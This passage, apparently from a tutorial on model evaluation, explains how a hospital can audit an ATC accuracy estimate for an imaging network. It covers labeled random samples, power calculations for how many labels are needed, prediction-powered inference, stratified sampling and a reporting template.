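The checks so far can expose a bad estimate, but hospital B needs labels to confirm that an estimate is right. Li and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample when the relationship between confidence and correctness may have changed, and labeling more whenever the estimate falls below the required level.

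The images must be a random sample of the target data. Labeling only the least confident ones would miss the errors above the threshold, which make ATC's estimate too high. The radiologists should not see the network's predictions, since these could influence their answers.

Suppose they label 200 images and find that the network classified 156 of them correctly, or 78%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22/200}$, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval is about 72% to 84%. ATC's estimate of 85% is above this interval, so it is too high. Some of the gap may come from an unlucky source sample rather than a shift, but this doesn't change the decision.

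The audit does not settle whether the network meets the 80% requirement, because the interval includes 80%. If the true accuracy is 78%, showing that it is below 80% would probably take about 3,400 labels. Most hospitals would do better to decide now whether to accept a network that is probably a little below the requirement.

### How many labels are enough

A labeled sample that gives an interval of plus or minus 5 points is too small to reliably detect a 5-point gap between ATC's estimate and the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, about 250 labels give that interval. The accuracy measured on the sample will be above 80% about half the time, and the interval will then usually include 85%, so an ATC estimate of 85% would look consistent with the sample.

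Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number of labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\Delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level,

$$n \ge \frac{a(1-a)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} ,$$

where $a$ is the true accuracy. These are the results for an ATC estimate of 85%:

| True accuracy | Gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
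| 75% | 10 points | about 150 |
| 80% | 5 points | about 500 |
| 82% | 3 points | about 1,290 |

An audit with 200 labels has only a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. It can catch a serious failure, but if it finds no significant difference, ATC's estimate could easily still be 5 points too high.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabeled images

The audit ignores the 10,000 unlabeled images, and a family of methods called prediction-powered inference puts them to use. With ATC as the source of predictions, the corrected estimate is

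$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,\big(\text{ATC}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \text{ATC}_{\text{labeled}}\big) ,$$

where both ATC figures use the same threshold and $\lambda$ determines how much weight they get. If the labeled sample happens to contain unusually easy images, ATC will be higher on it than on the full archive, and the correction lowers the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased. The uncorrected predictions have no such protection. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also computed intervals that treated predictions as if they were true labels, and in all of its demonstrations these missed the true value. A resampling interval around an uncorrected ATC estimate has the same defect.

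Suppose the 200 audited images divide like this:

| | Score above threshold | Score below threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 144 | 12 | 156 |
| Prediction wrong | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

ATC gives 86% on this sample and 85% on the archive. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 78 + (85 − 86) = 77%. Its standard error is 3.1 points, larger than the 2.9 points from the labels alone, because the threshold is wrong on 40 of the 200 images and the correction therefore adds more noise than it removes. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 77.6% with a standard error of 2.8 points.

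That is a small gain from 10,000 extra images. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth. Here that share is 0.12, so detecting a 5-point gap would take about 440 labels instead of 500. They also show that, in large samples, no unbiased method can do better if it has only a yes-or-no prediction for each image. The saving depends on accurate predictions for individual images, which ATC often doesn't provide.

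Confidence scores can be used for more than comparison with one threshold. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divide a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. This works even if the confidences are badly calibrated, because they only determine the groups. In a test on multiple-choice questions with the language model GPT-5.5, whose accuracy was 80.5%, 200 labels gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points. Labeling the same number of answers from every group gave 4.6 points, because most of the labels went to small groups.

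*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports efficiency gains of up to tenfold on image datasets, using groups based on predictions of the model's performance. By the rule of thumb, a tenfold gain requires predictions that explain 90% of the variation in performance, so it would be unwise to budget for one.

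Replacing the radiologists with a second model also saves less labeling than it appears to, since people must still label enough cases to measure how often that model is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of language models, with one model judging the other's answers. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit, even under favorable assumptions. No pair needed fewer on a second set of questions, which included images.

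### What to report

An ATC estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was made and what it has survived. For hospital B, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| ATC estimate | 85% on 10,000 images; resampling interval 82% to 88% |
| Score and calibration | Maximum confidence, two classes, no temperature scaling |
| Source sample | 2,000 random held-out images with 200 errors |
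| Expected shift | Different scanner and older patients; same diagnostic criteria |
| Class proportions | 30% predicted, 25% in discharge records, so at least 5% of predictions are wrong; consistent with the estimate |
| Rehearsals | 2 points too high, 1 too low and 6 too high at three partner hospitals |
| Other estimators | AC 88%, COT 80% |
| Labeled audit | 156 of 200 correct: 78%, interval 72% to 84%; ATC's estimate rejected |

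Once available, an audit's result should replace ATC's estimate as the main reported accuracy. The labels can also provide a new threshold for hospital B, set so that 78% of the audited images score above it. This threshold would be imprecise because it would depend on only 44 errors, but it would be based on B's own images. It could help monitor later images from B until the scanner or the patients change again, when the hospital would need a new audit.
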